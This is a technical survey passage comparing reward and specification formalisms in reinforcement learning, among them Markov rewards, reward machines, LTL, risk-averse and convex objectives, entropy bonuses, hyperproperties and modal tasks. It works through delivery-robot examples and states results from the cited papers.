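Some objectives rank policies using only their expected returns J₁, …, Jₖ under k Markov rewards R₁, …, Rₖ with the same discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove that if a single Markov reward gives the same ranking as such an objective, then some weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ does too.

To see why, let R be a single reward that gives the right ranking. Two policies with the same k returns must tie, so they have the same value under R. From a point in the interior of the polytope, move a short distance in a direction that changes none of the k returns. The new point also belongs to some policy, so the value under R doesn't change. The value under R is therefore a linear function that stays constant in every direction that leaves the returns under R₁, …, Rₖ unchanged. By a standard result in linear algebra, it is a weighted sum of those returns, plus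 a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

The published proof relies on a lemma that the set of occupancy measures is open, meaning that it contains none of its boundary. The lemma is wrong as stated, because the set is a polytope and so contains its boundary. The theorem still holds, because the argument needs only one interior point to start from.

In the fairness example, a weighted sum gives the value pw₁ + (1 − p)w₂, which is never highest only at p = 0.5. Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. Harsanyi showed that if the preferences of a group and its members all follow expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a fair lottery for a good can be better than giving it to either person for certain,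 and the example of the two customers is such a case.

The theorem also rules out most constrained objectives. A Markov reward can express the objective of maximising J₂ subject to J₁ reaching a threshold only in degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold. The same is true of ranking policies by how many of several thresholds they reach, because that count takes only a few values, while the value under a Markov reward varies continuously with the policy unless it is the same for all policies.

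Skalse and Abate state that a single Markov reward can rank policies by the smallest of several returns only if the same reward always has the lowest return. It can also do so in other cases. If J₂ = 2J₁ − 1, for example, J₂ is lower when J₁ is below 1, and J₁ is lower when J₁ is above 1. The smaller of the two still rises whenever J₁ rises, so R₁ alone ranks all policies correctly.

### Why Markov rewards cannot express aversion to risk

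A cautious designer may prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble has a mean of 5.5. Economists model this preference by maximising the expected value of a concave function, which rises less and less steeply. With the square root, the guaranteed return is worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. The coin-flip argument does not rule out this objective, because it is the expected value of a function of single runs. Markov rewards still cannot express it, because they have no memory.

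Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards with a discount factor of at least ½ rank all sequences of states and actions the same way, then their returns differ only by a scale factor and an added constant. Therefore, except in trivial cases, no Markov reward can have a return equal to the square root of another's.

The proof is geometric, but an example shows the main idea. Suppose waiting earns 0, delivering a letter earns 1 and delivering a parcel earns 4. With γ = 0.9, delivering a letter at every step has a return of 10. When γ is at least ½, the robot can split the total discounted weight between two actions in any proportion by choosing when to take each. Some sequence of parcels and waits therefore puts exactly a quarter of the weight on parcels and also has a return of 10. Any other reward with the same ranking must also give these two sequences equal returns, so it must place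 the letter a quarter of the way from waiting to the parcel. Taking square roots of the three rewards would change the ranking, because it gives 0, 1 and 2, which places the letter halfway. The same comparison works for any three transitions, so the new reward can only rescale and shift the old one.

The theorem covers all sequences, including those the environment cannot produce. Skalse and Abate point out that in a tree-shaped environment, where each state can be reached in only one way, a Markov reward can express any function of the return. Each state in such a tree records the whole history, but it would only need to record the return so far for this to hold.

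### Adding a running total to the state

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) adds a running total called the stock to the environment's state. Without discounting, the stock is an initial value plus all rewards so far. With a discount factor γ, each reward r changes the stock from c to (c + r)/γ, which puts past rewards on the same scale as future ones.

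To maximise the expected value of f(return), the designer can again reward each step with the change in utility, which is the change in f(c) when there is no discounting. With the square root and an initial stock of 0, the first unit of return earns a reward of 1, the second 0.41 and the third 0.32. The optimal choice can now depend on the stock accumulated so far. At a stock of 0, a certain 5 beats the even chance of 11. At a stock of 100, the robot should gamble, because the certain 5 gives a utility of √105 ≈ 10.25 and the gamble averages about 10.27.

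For undiscounted episodes of limited length, the method works for every expected utility. Exponential utilities don't even need the stock, because past rewards then multiply the utility of every option by the same factor. With discounting, f must satisfy

f(γx) = αf(x) + (1 − α)f(0)

for some α between 0 and 1, so that rescaling the stock does not change any preference. For endless discounted runs, the guarantee also requires a limit on how steep f can be. The distance to a target total, −|x|, meets both conditions, while the square root meets only the first because it is infinitely steep at 0.

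The average return in the worst 10% of runs takes an extra step, because it is not an expected value of any function of runs. For a target b, penalise each run by the amount by which its return falls short of b. The average over the worst 10% of runs is the largest value, over all b, of

b − 10 × (expected shortfall below b).

Suppose a safe route always returns 5, and a risky one returns 11 with probability 0.95 and 0 otherwise. In the worst 10% of its runs, the risky route returns 0 half the time and 11 half the time, which averages 5.5.

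| Target b | Safe route | Risky route |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 11 | −49 | 5.5 |

A planner that keeps a running total can find the best policy for each fixed target, and a search over targets then finds the best policy overall. Here that is the risky route, with b = 11. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that searching a fine enough grid of targets gets as close to the optimum as the designer wants.

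This recovers an optimal policy but not the designer's ordering of policies. For example, a third route that returns 11 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise averages 0 over its worst 10% of runs, so the designer ranks it below the safe route. But with b = 11, it scores −11, above the safe route's −49.

The same search also works for a penalty on variance, because variance is the expected squared distance from a target, minimised over all targets. The search does not help with the two customers. Ávila Pires and colleagues consider the objective of matching a reference distribution, such as an even chance of 0 or 1. A guaranteed 0 and a guaranteed 1 are equally far from this distribution, while a coin flip between them matches it exactly. Their method cannot optimise this objective directly, even with the stock.

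Their planning method compares whole distributions of returns instead of expected returns, so it can handle one kind of objective that no reward on states and stock can express. For example, the objective "the return must never be negative" gives a policy a score of 1 if it is certain to meet this condition and 0 otherwise. A coin flip between a policy that always meets the condition and one that never does therefore scores 0, whereas an expected value would put it halfway between the two policies. The method can find an optimal policy for this objective in undiscounted episodes of limited length.

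A designer can also change the task by changing the initial stock. If each apple earns 1 and the agent tries to finish with a stock of 0, an initial stock of −3 makes it collect three apples. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single agent on the video game Pong that could reach various requested scores when they changed its initial stock.

### A reward that changes during training

Zahavy and colleagues address objectives where choosing between two plans by coin flip can beat either plan alone. They minimise a convex function of the occupancy measure, so the value of a mixture is never higher than the average of the values of the measures mixed. Their examples include satisfying constraints, visiting all states as evenly as possible, and imitating an expert by matching its occupancy measure. Maximising the smaller of two expected services also fits, because the negative of that objective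 is convex.

They first prove that, for some of these objectives, no fixed Markov reward has the same set of optimal policies. In the collision example, with a reward of 1 per delivery and a penalty of 10 per collision, the safe plan has an expected reward of 1 and the risky plan has 3 − 0.2 × 10 = 1. All mixtures of the two then tie, including those that break the 10% limit. With any other penalty, one of the two plans has a higher expected reward than every mixture.

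Their solution is a game played in rounds. In each round, one algorithm sets a reward based on the policies so far, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm finds a good policy for it. In the two-customer example, the robot could be rewarded for serving whichever customer the earlier policies served less. It then alternates between plans A and B. After 101 rounds, it has served one customer 51 times and the other 50, so the smaller average is about 0.495. The average of the policies' occupancy measures approaches the optimum, although no single round produces the right policy. With suitable algorithms, the error after K rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K. To use the result, the designer can pick one of the K policies at random before each run.

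Reward is "enough" in this sense only because it may depend on policies from earlier rounds. Such a reward isn't a function of a single run, so the method is compatible with the coin-flip argument. If the cost is not convex, as with the probability threshold, the method gives only lower and upper bounds on the best value. For smooth functions of several expected returns, Skalse and Abate suggest adjusting the policy step by step in the direction that improves the objective, but do not test this.

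Convex objectives also make planning harder. Standard methods plan backwards from the final step, which works because the best action in a state depends only on what can happen afterwards. In the two-customer example, the best action also depends on how often the robot serves each customer in other runs. *Online Episodic Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Moreno, Eldowa and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns without knowing the transition probabilities. Its regret, the total shortfall compared with the best fixed policy, is close to the lowest possible. *Online Markov Decision Processes with Terminal Law Constraints* (2026) uses the same kind of objective to look for optimal periodic policies.

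These guarantees concern averages over many runs, so a customer who orders only once still gets either a parcel or nothing. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) describes a trade-off between two versions of convex objectives. The version for infinitely many runs can express more policy orderings but, unlike the version for a limited number of runs, cannot fully order individual trajectories.

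The two methods can work together. For each target b, a hard limit on variance becomes a limit on the return's expected squared distance from b. When the state includes the running total, this is an ordinary constraint on an expected return, which the changing reward can handle.

### Deriving entropy bonuses from preferences

Many learning algorithms reward a policy for choosing actions randomly. At each state they add H/β to the expected return, where H = −Σ π(a) log π(a) is the entropy of the policy's action probabilities π(a), and a larger β means a smaller bonus. This bonus breaks the independence axiom because it makes a random choice worth more than the average of its options.

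Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, resolves the conflict by applying the independence axiom to randomness in the environment but not to the agent's own choices. Those choices may be worth more because the agent could have chosen differently, and two further axioms determine this bonus.

The first axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, has two parts. The ratio of the probabilities of two actions must depend only on the difference between their values, and an action's probability must depend only on how much value the agent would lose without that action. The second axiom, monotonicity, requires that better actions be more likely and that improving an option never reduce the overall value.

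With at least three actions, the first part implies that the probabilities are proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is an action's value. Let ψ(d) be the ratio of two actions' probabilities when their values differ by d. Comparing three actions gives ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), and the only increasing solutions are exponentials. Pitis derives the entropy bonus by adding the actions to the menu in different orders and requiring the total value to be the same for each order.

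In the store room, with a reward of 1 per delivery and γ = 0.9, the corridor is worth 1, the hall 0.9 and the packing area 0. With β = 10, the robot takes the corridor with probability 0.73 and the hall with probability 0.27. The choice is worth 1.03, more than any single route. The robot also drives into the shelf about three times in 100,000, because every action has a positive probability.

This account covers only the entropy of the actions at each state. It doesn't justify a bonus for visiting many different states, or a preference for fairness. The axioms are also strong. Pitis says that much of the result depends on the condition on lost value, and that independence of irrelevant alternatives fails when actions are similar. If the corridor had two identical doors, the robot would use the corridor with probability 0.84 instead of 0.73, even though the second door adds no new route.

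Randomising can also protect against errors in the reward. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) proves that planning for the worst reward function in a given set is equivalent to planning with a penalty that depends on the policy's action probabilities. Suppose an adversary can change the rewards in a state as long as the squared changes add up to at most ε². A policy that always takes one action can lose ε, while one that splits evenly between two actions can lose only about 0.71ε. As with the two customers, the objective takes a minimum after averaging over the policy's choices, so a coin flip between two equally good actions is better than always taking either one.

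## Pairwise comparison of the formalisms by policy ordering

The earlier sections compared formalisms a few at a time, often using different definitions of what it means to express a task. Subramani and colleagues apply one definition to 17 formalisms and prove an answer for all 289 ordered pairs, including each formalism paired with itself.

In this comparison, formalism X can express formalism Y if, in every finite environment, X can produce every policy ordering that Y can. The orderings cover all stationary policies, including those that choose actions at random, and ties must match too. Proving that X can express Y requires a method that works in every environment, but a single ordering in one environment that Y can produce and X cannot is enough to disprove it. The designer knows the transition probabilities and may write a new specification for each environment, with a new discount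 factor if necessary. X can express Y in 141 pairs and cannot in 148.

### From Markov rewards to arbitrary orderings

The results form a diagram in which each formalism is above those it can express. Markov rewards, limit averages of Markov rewards, and LTL are at the bottom because none of them can express any of the other 16 formalisms.

Three extensions rank directly above Markov rewards in expressive power: reward machines, rewards with a bonus or penalty for the policy's action probabilities (such as entropy), and functions of the expected return (such as a threshold). None of the three can express another, and none can express LTL or limit averages.

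At the next level up, an objective scores each run with an arbitrary function and averages the scores over runs. Such objectives can express Markov rewards, reward machines, LTL and limit averages, but not entropy bonuses or thresholds. An arbitrary function of the whole distribution over runs can express all of these.

Above that, the diagram splits into two branches. On one, the designer assigns a number directly to each policy. On the other, the designer ranks the distributions over runs in any order, without using numbers. Neither branch can express everything the other can. Numbers assigned to policies can separate two policies that differ only in a state neither reaches, while a ranking of distributions cannot, because both policies produce the same distribution. Some rankings of distributions, however, cannot be represented by real numbers.

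Some lexicographic rankings of policies cannot be represented by giving each policy a real number, higher for better policies. Suppose an agent makes two choices, taking the preferred action with probability a the first time and b the second, and the designer compares b only when a is equal. If numbers represented this ranking, then for each a the policies with b = 0 and b = 1 would have different numbers, with an interval between them. The intervals for different values of a could not overlap, so each would contain a different rational number. This is impossible because there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are rational numbers.

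At the top is the formalism in which the designer simply lists the whole ordering. It can express everything by definition.

### Separating the four main formalisms

Reward machines can express Markov rewards, but this is the only case among Markov rewards, reward machines, LTL and limit averages where one formalism can express another. The table gives a counterexample for each "no".

| Can the row express the column? | Markov rewards | Reward machines | LTL | Limit averages |
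|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov rewards | – | No: exactly one lamp | No: button | No: button |
| Reward machines | Yes | – | No: button | No: button |
| LTL | No: three policies | No: three policies | – | No: three policies |
| Limit averages | No: two routes | No: two routes | No: two routes | – |

In the button example, an agent can wait or press a button at each step, and pressing it moves the agent permanently to another state. The task is to never press the button. A stationary policy presses it with a fixed probability α at each step, so if α is above 0, the agent is certain to press it eventually. The table compares the formula □¬press with a reward of 1 for each step that starts with the button unpressed.

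| α | Probability that the formula holds | Limit average | Discounted return, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 99.0 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 50.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The formula and the limit average rank never pressing first and all other policies equal. No discounted reward machine can produce this ordering. When α is tiny, the agent almost certainly doesn't press within any fixed number of steps, and discounting makes later rewards negligible. The policy's value therefore approaches the value of never pressing as α approaches 0. If all policies with α above 0 have the same value, never pressing must have that value too.

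Alur and colleagues used a similar argument for environments with unknown transition probabilities, where discounting can make the wrong policy optimal. Here the environment is known, and a reward of −1 for pressing makes never pressing the only optimal policy. The formalisms differ only in how they rank the other policies.

If orderings matter because training often returns an imperfect policy, the discounted ordering is more useful here. A learner that still explores a little has α above 0, and LTL ranks a policy that presses once in a million steps the same as one that presses immediately.

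The counterexample against LTL has one state and three actions, and each deterministic policy repeats one action forever. Each policy therefore produces a single run. An LTL formula is either true or false of a run, so it cannot rank all three policies strictly. Markov rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for the three actions can, whether the rewards are discounted or averaged. If the environment is random enough, an LTL formula can rank three policies strictly, for example when they satisfy it with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A designer can also assign different rewards to several formulas, as Bacchus and colleagues did, but the LTL formalism in this comparison allows only one formula.

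Limit averages cannot distinguish two policies that differ only at the start. The delivery robot ends up in the office forever whether it takes the corridor or the hall, so every Markov reward gives both routes the same long-run average. A discounted reward for entering the corridor distinguishes them, as does the formula "eventually take the corridor".

Markov rewards cannot express "exactly one lamp on", but a reward machine or an LTL formula can, by comparing each setting with the previous one. Applying a function to the expected return also works and needs no memory. Suppose the robot starts in either room with equal probability and γ = 0.9. In room A it receives 1 for "on" and −1 for "off", and in room B the signs are reversed. The policy (on, off) has an expected return of 10, (off, on) has −10, and (on, on) and (off, off) have 0. The absolute value of the expected return is then 10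 for both policies that keep exactly one lamp on and 0 for the other two.

### Why published comparisons disagree

Researchers have placed reward machines below LTL, translated logics into reward machines, and found the two incomparable. They mean different things by "express".

| Claim | Meaning of "express" | Traces | Reward criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward machines are weaker than LTL (*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*) | Picks out the same set of traces | Finite for machines, infinite for LTL | None |
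| Reward machines can replace several logics (Camacho and colleagues) | Outputs the rewards attached to the formulas | Finite, or infinite if a finite beginning settles the formula | Any |
| No reward machine can replace "eventually reach" or "always stay safe" (Alur and colleagues) | Preserves optimality for all transition probabilities | Infinite | Discounted |
| Some reward machine can replace any LTL formula (*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*) | Preserves optimality for all transition probabilities | Infinite | Limit average |
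| A reward machine can replace any discounted LTL formula with one discount factor (Alur and colleagues) | Gives every trace the same value | Infinite | Discounted |
| Reward machines and LTL are incomparable (Subramani and colleagues) | Gives the same ordering of stationary policies in a known environment | Infinite | Discounted |
| Some tasks have no Markov reward (Abel and colleagues) | Ranks every acceptable policy above every other | Infinite | Discounted |

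Temporal logic and reward machines work well together on finite traces. Olivieri and colleagues, for example, write tasks in an extension of LTLf and train agents with a method designed for reward machines. But even on finite traces, a translation from logic to a reward machine that outputs the right rewards may not rank policies by their probability of success, because discounting can favour a faster policy over a more reliable one.

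On infinite traces, the way rewards are aggregated matters more than the machine that assigns them. The 17 formalisms include discounted reward machines and limit averages of Markov rewards, but not reward machines with limit averages. The button and two-route counterexamples don't apply to that combination, because a machine can record a button press or a trip through the corridor in its state and make every later reward depend on it. The finding that reward machines and LTL are incomparable therefore doesn't automatically extend to reward machines with limit averages.

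### Limits of the comparison

Restricting the comparison to stationary policies suits Markov rewards better than reward machines. Suppose a robot must walk to the end of a corridor and back, and the state records only the robot's position. At the midpoint, a deterministic stationary policy always chooses the same direction, so it can't complete the task. A reward machine can detect when the task is complete, but a stationary policy can't use the machine's memory to complete it.

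Every "no" answer still holds for policies with memory, because a formalism that can't order the stationary policies correctly can't order a larger set that contains them. Some of the "yes" answers, however, no longer hold. Orderings of occupancy measures are near the top of the diagram for stationary policies, but they can't express reward machines once policies have memory, because two policies can then have the same occupancy measure and receive different rewards. This happens with the robots that flip a coin once to decide how to set both lamps.

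Subramani and colleagues also carry over the result that a function of single runs can reproduce any limit-average objective. This requires an extra convention for averages that never converge. For example, if a robot with memory alternates between work and rest in blocks that keep doubling in length, its average reward keeps rising and falling.

Some equivalences in the diagram depend on unrealistic precision. For example, an arbitrary function of a run's discounted return is as expressive as an arbitrary function of the run itself. In the proof, the rewards and discount factor are chosen so that the return encodes the whole run. Suppose there are ten possible transitions, numbered 0 to 9, each transition's reward is its number, and γ = 0.01. The return of a run that begins with transitions 3, 7 and 2 then begins with 3.0702, and each later transition fills the next two digits. A function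 can decode this number and assign the run any value. But a computer's usual number format holds about 16 digits, enough for only eight transitions.

The equivalence also requires functions that are not increasing, which makes them unsuitable as measures of risk aversion. An increasing function, such as the square root, ranks single runs in the same order as the original return. If the robot always starts in room A, each lamp policy produces one run, so no increasing function of a Markov return can express "exactly one lamp on".

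Another equivalence uses one reward function for every possible transition. In an environment with 20 states and 4 actions, this takes 20 × 4 × 20 = 1,600 reward functions. Subramani and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison with limits on numerical precision, the functions allowed and the number of rewards.

They also ask whether designers gain much from the levels above functions of single runs. In an environment with finitely many possible runs, any ordering of distributions over runs that needs a higher level must violate the independence or continuity axiom. For some designers, that is a good reason to use only functions of single runs. But treating two customers fairly is a sensible goal that violates independence, so it needs a higher level.

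### Goal languages and their convenience

Expressive power is only one reason to choose a formalism. Abel and Ho rate goal languages on both expressive power and convenience. One convenience is support for dynamic programming, which calculates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. The table gives seven of their eleven ratings.

| Goal language | Convenience | Expressive power |
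|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Dynamic programming | Baseline |
| Average reward | Dynamic programming | Greater |
| Distributional (predicts the whole distribution of returns) | Dynamic programming, generalisation | Same |
| Constrained | Dynamic programming | Greater |
| Lexicographic | No dynamic programming | Greater |
| Temporal logic | Dynamic programming, logical structure | Greater, with time and regular expressions |
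| Programs that output rewards | Varies | Greater, with time and composition |

The ratings are a useful overview but don't follow from a single test. If "greater" means expressing everything that Markov rewards can and more, it is too strong for average reward and for LTL. Each can express some policy orderings that Markov rewards can't, but misses others that they can. The temporal logic entry also combines temporal logic with reward machines. Abel and Ho note that reward machines often represent temporal-logic goals, and the work they cite for this entry is about reward machines. Regular expressions have the same expressive power as a reward machine's memory, which is more than LTLf has.

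The ratings for constrained and lexicographic goals seem to be swapped. Shakerinava and colleagues found that under a constraint, the best stationary policy can depend on where the agent starts, which makes that policy harder to work out state by state.

Abel and Ho also consider how easily a designer can combine goals. In their example, one goal is for a rat to reach a big cheese and a small blue one, and another is for it to reach the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the best paths for each goal may send the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. The designer has to combine the goals first and then plan again. Combining goals is easy in LTL, since "and" joins two formulas. Abel and Ho report that, under a few assumptions, ordinary rewards also support "and", "or" and "not".

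Two specifications in the same language can order policies the same way and still differ in convenience. For example, a designer can give each state a score Φ and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The agent then gets feedback sooner. Over a whole run, the discounted extra rewards cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so every policy's value from s₀ changes by the same amount and the ordering stays the same. Abel and Ho compare this to a marathon runner who aims to beat the previous day's time. The runner must also count slower days as losses, because otherwise the best strategy is to slow down and improve repeatedly.

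## Requirements that no property of single traces can express

Suppose the delivery robot carries medicine on half its runs and mail on the other half, and people who see it pass should not be able to tell which it is carrying. They see only whether it takes the corridor or the hall. The table shows how often each combination of parcel and route occurs under four policies, and how often an observer who knows the policy guesses the parcel correctly.

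| Policy | Medicine, corridor | Medicine, hall | Mail, corridor | Mail, hall | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip for the route | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Medicine by corridor, mail by hall | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Medicine by hall, mail by corridor | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| Usually medicine by corridor, mail by hall | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% | 98% |

Choosing the route by coin flip hides whether the delivery is medicine or mail, while always sending medicine by the corridor and mail by the hall reveals it. Every trace of the revealing policy is also a trace of the coin flip, so any formula or automaton that accepts all traces of the coin flip also accepts all traces of the revealing policy. Numerical rewards don't help either, because the coin flip is an even mixture of the two revealing policies, so its expected return is the average of theirs and can't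 be higher than both.

### Properties of sets of traces

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces. A system satisfies it if the system's whole set of traces is one of those sets. An ordinary property P corresponds to the hyperproperty that contains every subset of P, so removing traces from a system that satisfies P can never make it violate P. Removing traces can make a system violate some other hyperproperties, as the robot example shows. This matters to engineers who start from a design that leaves some choices open and settle them later. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a program that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. A version that always outputs the secret bit only removes behaviour that the design allowed, but it leaks the secret completely.

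Hyperproperties also cover requirements unrelated to secrecy. Requiring the average response time to be below one second in every run is a property of single traces, but requiring the average over all runs to be below one second is not, because a slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast.

Safety has a counterpart for hyperproperties, in which a finite set of finite traces is enough to prove a violation. If two traces are always enough, an engineer can run two copies of the system side by side and check an ordinary safety property of the pair. The robot's secrecy requirement is not of this kind. An observer who has seen medicine in the corridor and mail in the hall can't conclude that the robot leaks, because later runs may include the missing combinations.

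The last policy in the table has the same four possible traces as the coin flip, so a hyperproperty that ignores probabilities can't distinguish them. Clarkson and Schneider handle such cases by recording transition probabilities in the states. They can then require each observable sequence to have the same probability whatever the secret is. The coin flip meets this requirement, since the robot takes the corridor half the time with either parcel. Under the last policy, the robot violates it by taking the corridor 98% of the time with medicine and 2% with mail.

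### HyperLTL and its costs

HyperLTL, which Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, puts quantifiers over traces in front of an LTL formula. Each proposition carries the name of the trace it describes. If *medicine* and *corridor* stay true throughout a run with that parcel or route, secrecy for the robot becomes

∀π ∀π′ ∃π″ □((medicine_π ↔ medicine_π″) ∧ (corridor_π′ ↔ corridor_π″)).

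For any two runs π and π′, there must be a run with the parcel of π and the route of π′. The coin flip satisfies this because all four combinations of parcel and route exist. If medicine always goes by the corridor and mail by the hall, let π be a medicine run and π′ a mail run. The formula then requires a run with medicine in the hall, which doesn't exist.

Observational determinism is a stricter requirement that compares only two runs at a time. If their public inputs match, they must look the same to an observer. The robot that flips a coin violates this requirement, even though its route varies for harmless reasons, but a robot that always takes the corridor satisfies it.

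*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2023) surveys the computational complexity of working with HyperLTL. The table gives the complexity of checking a system in terms of the system's size, for a fixed formula.

| Trace quantifiers | Can any set of traces satisfy the formula? | Does a given finite system satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| All ∀, or all ∃ | PSPACE-complete, as for LTL | Logarithmic memory, with nondeterminism |
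| ∃, then ∀ | Exponential memory | PSPACE-complete |
| ∀, then ∃ | Undecidable | PSPACE-complete |

Each further switch between ∀ and ∃ makes checking a system exponentially harder. The secrecy formula has one switch, so checking a finite model is feasible in principle, but no algorithm can always tell whether requirements of this form contradict each other. Finding a controller from the formula alone is undecidable even with only ∀ quantifiers. It becomes decidable if the designer supplies a finite model and the algorithm only chooses which controllable transitions to remove.

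HyperLTL can't express some simple comparisons. For example, it can't state that all runs deliver by a common deadline unless the designer specifies it. Finkbeiner adds that privacy, explainability and fairness arguably fit the general definition of a hyperproperty, but that no specification language yet covers them all.

Several logics add probabilities to hyperproperties for MDPs. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) introduces one that quantifies over both policies and traces, and shows that checking it is undecidable in general. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020) shows the same for a related logic when policies can use randomness and memory, but shows that checking is decidable for deterministic policies without memory. Such policies can't choose a route at random,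 but the robot can still keep its secret by always taking the corridor, so the restriction matters only if it must use both routes. *Deductive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (Andriushchenko, Bartocci and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that searches a family of controllers at once and was considerably faster than an earlier tool for the same logic.

### Learning from a HyperLTL formula

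These methods start from a known model. *HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) instead trains policies when the transition probabilities are unknown. In its main example, a firefighter and a medic move on a grid. The firefighter must put out every fire and the medic must reach every victim. They must stay within two cells of each other, and the medic may not enter a burning cell until the firefighter has put out the fire. The formula has the form "for every firefighter path, there is a medic path such that …".

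HypRL first replaces "there is a medic path" with a function that gives a medic path for each firefighter path. This step, called Skolemization, leaves only ∀ quantifiers over traces. HypRL then combines the two paths into one sequence of pairs and computes a robustness score, using minimums and maximums as signal temporal logic does. At each step, the reward is the score of the paths so far, and a standard learning algorithm trains both policies on this reward.

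In one experiment, two agents had to reach separate goals without colliding. Hsu and colleagues compared CQ-learning, a multi-agent algorithm, with versions that added HypRL or a shield (a program that blocks unsafe actions). The table gives average steps and collisions after 1,000 training episodes.

| Map | CQ-learning alone | With a shield | With HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 28.0 steps, 0.19 collisions | 17.4 steps, none | 7.6 steps, 0.25 collisions |
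| Pentagon | 36.5 steps, 0.28 collisions | 75.2 steps, none | 11.9 steps, 0.53 collisions |
| SUNY | 12.0 steps, 0.01 collisions | 11.5 steps, none | 12.5 steps, none |
| MIT | 41.3 steps, 0.20 collisions | 33.5 steps, none | 23.2 steps, none |

HypRL found the shortest routes on three maps, but its agents collided on two of them, while the shielded agents did not. In the fire example on a 3-by-3 grid, the medic rescued all victims after about 144 steps, compared with 787 with a hand-designed reward. Hsu and colleagues wrote the robustness functions by hand and included the distance to each goal, so some of the improvement may come from more informative feedback rather than from the logic.

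Hsu and colleagues optimise expected robustness, which can be high even for a policy that usually violates the formula. Their optimal policies therefore do not in general maximise the probability of satisfying the formula, although they state that they do.

HypRL also doesn't solve the secrecy problem. It scores one combined run at a time, with one path per agent. A single trace of the two-agent system already records such a run, so an LTL formula over joint labels could require the same behaviour from the firefighter and the medic. Secrecy, however, depends on all the runs of one policy. Given the secrecy formula, HypRL would train three policies. The third could produce the missing run with medicine in the hall while the other two still revealed their parcels. None of HypRL's main case studies concerns secrecy.

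### Keeping a way back

A designer may want the robot to be able to return to the dock at any time, whether or not it ever does. Suppose the robot can wait at the dock or enter the store room, where it can stay or try to leave. In building 1 the store-room door opens from both sides, and in building 2 it opens only from outside. The designer wants the robot to be in the store room, provided it can come back.

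One robot waits at the dock forever, and another enters the store room and stays there. In building 1 the designer prefers the robot that enters the store room, and in building 2 the one that waits at the dock. But each robot produces the same run in both buildings, so any score based on runs ranks the two robots the same way in both. Markov rewards, reward machines and LTL therefore cannot express the designer's preference. Hyperproperties of the set of traces that a policy produces cannot express it either, because that set is also the same in both buildings.

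Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, because they depend on what is possible as well as on what happens. A modal reward R(s, a, τ) depends on the environment's transition function τ as well as the state and action. For example, it could give 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering a state with no way back to the start. In any one environment, a designer can fill in the known τ and obtain an ordinary Markov reward. Skalse and Abate prove that if the dependence on τ ever affects the ranking of policies, no ordinary reward works in all environments. This half of the theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, and the example of the two buildings shows that the dependence can affect the ranking.

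They also argue that modal tasks can make a robot safer when its training simulator is inaccurate. A robot that avoids states from which it could quickly reach danger has some margin of safety if the simulator underestimates a risk.

Branching-time logics can state these requirements directly. In computation tree logic (CTL), every temporal operator comes with a quantifier over possible futures. The requirement that a return always remain possible is

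∀□∃◇dock.

The formula requires that, from every point on every path, some continuation reaches the dock. It is true in building 1 and false in building 2 when applied to all the actions the environment allows. To judge a particular policy, the designer should apply ∀□ to the states that the policy visits, but let ∃◇ range over all available actions. If both quantifiers cover only what the policy does, a robot that chooses to stay in the store room fails the requirement even in building 1.

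CTL can't express the secrecy requirement. Clarkson and colleagues explain that even in its extension CTL\*, each new path quantifier discards the previous path, so a formula can never compare two paths. HyperLTL keeps several paths but puts all its quantifiers at the start, so it can't express what is still possible from a later point. Their logic HyperCTL\* keeps several paths and also allows quantifiers later in the formula.

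Probabilistic CTL (PCTL) replaces "all" and "some" with bounds on probability. With a fixed policy, the formula

P≥1 □ (P≥0.9 ◇dock)

requires the robot to have at least a 90% chance of returning from every point that it can reach. This is stricter than a 90% chance at the outset. If 95% of runs return and the rest end behind a locked door, the robot meets the bound at the start but violates it behind the door.

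Checking a PCTL formula for a known system is decidable, but finding a policy that satisfies the formula is harder. Finding a deterministic policy without memory is NP-complete. For policies with memory, *Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL* (2022) reports an earlier proof that the problem is undecidable, but *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) lists the case with memory and randomisation as unknown. The reported proof is stronger evidence than the "unknown" entry, unless the two papers define the logic differently. For the larger logic PCTL\*, *Tableaux for Policy Synthesis for MDPs with PCTL\* Constraints* (Baumgartner, Thiébaux and Trevizan, 2017) avoids undecidability by limiting the policy's memory in advance.

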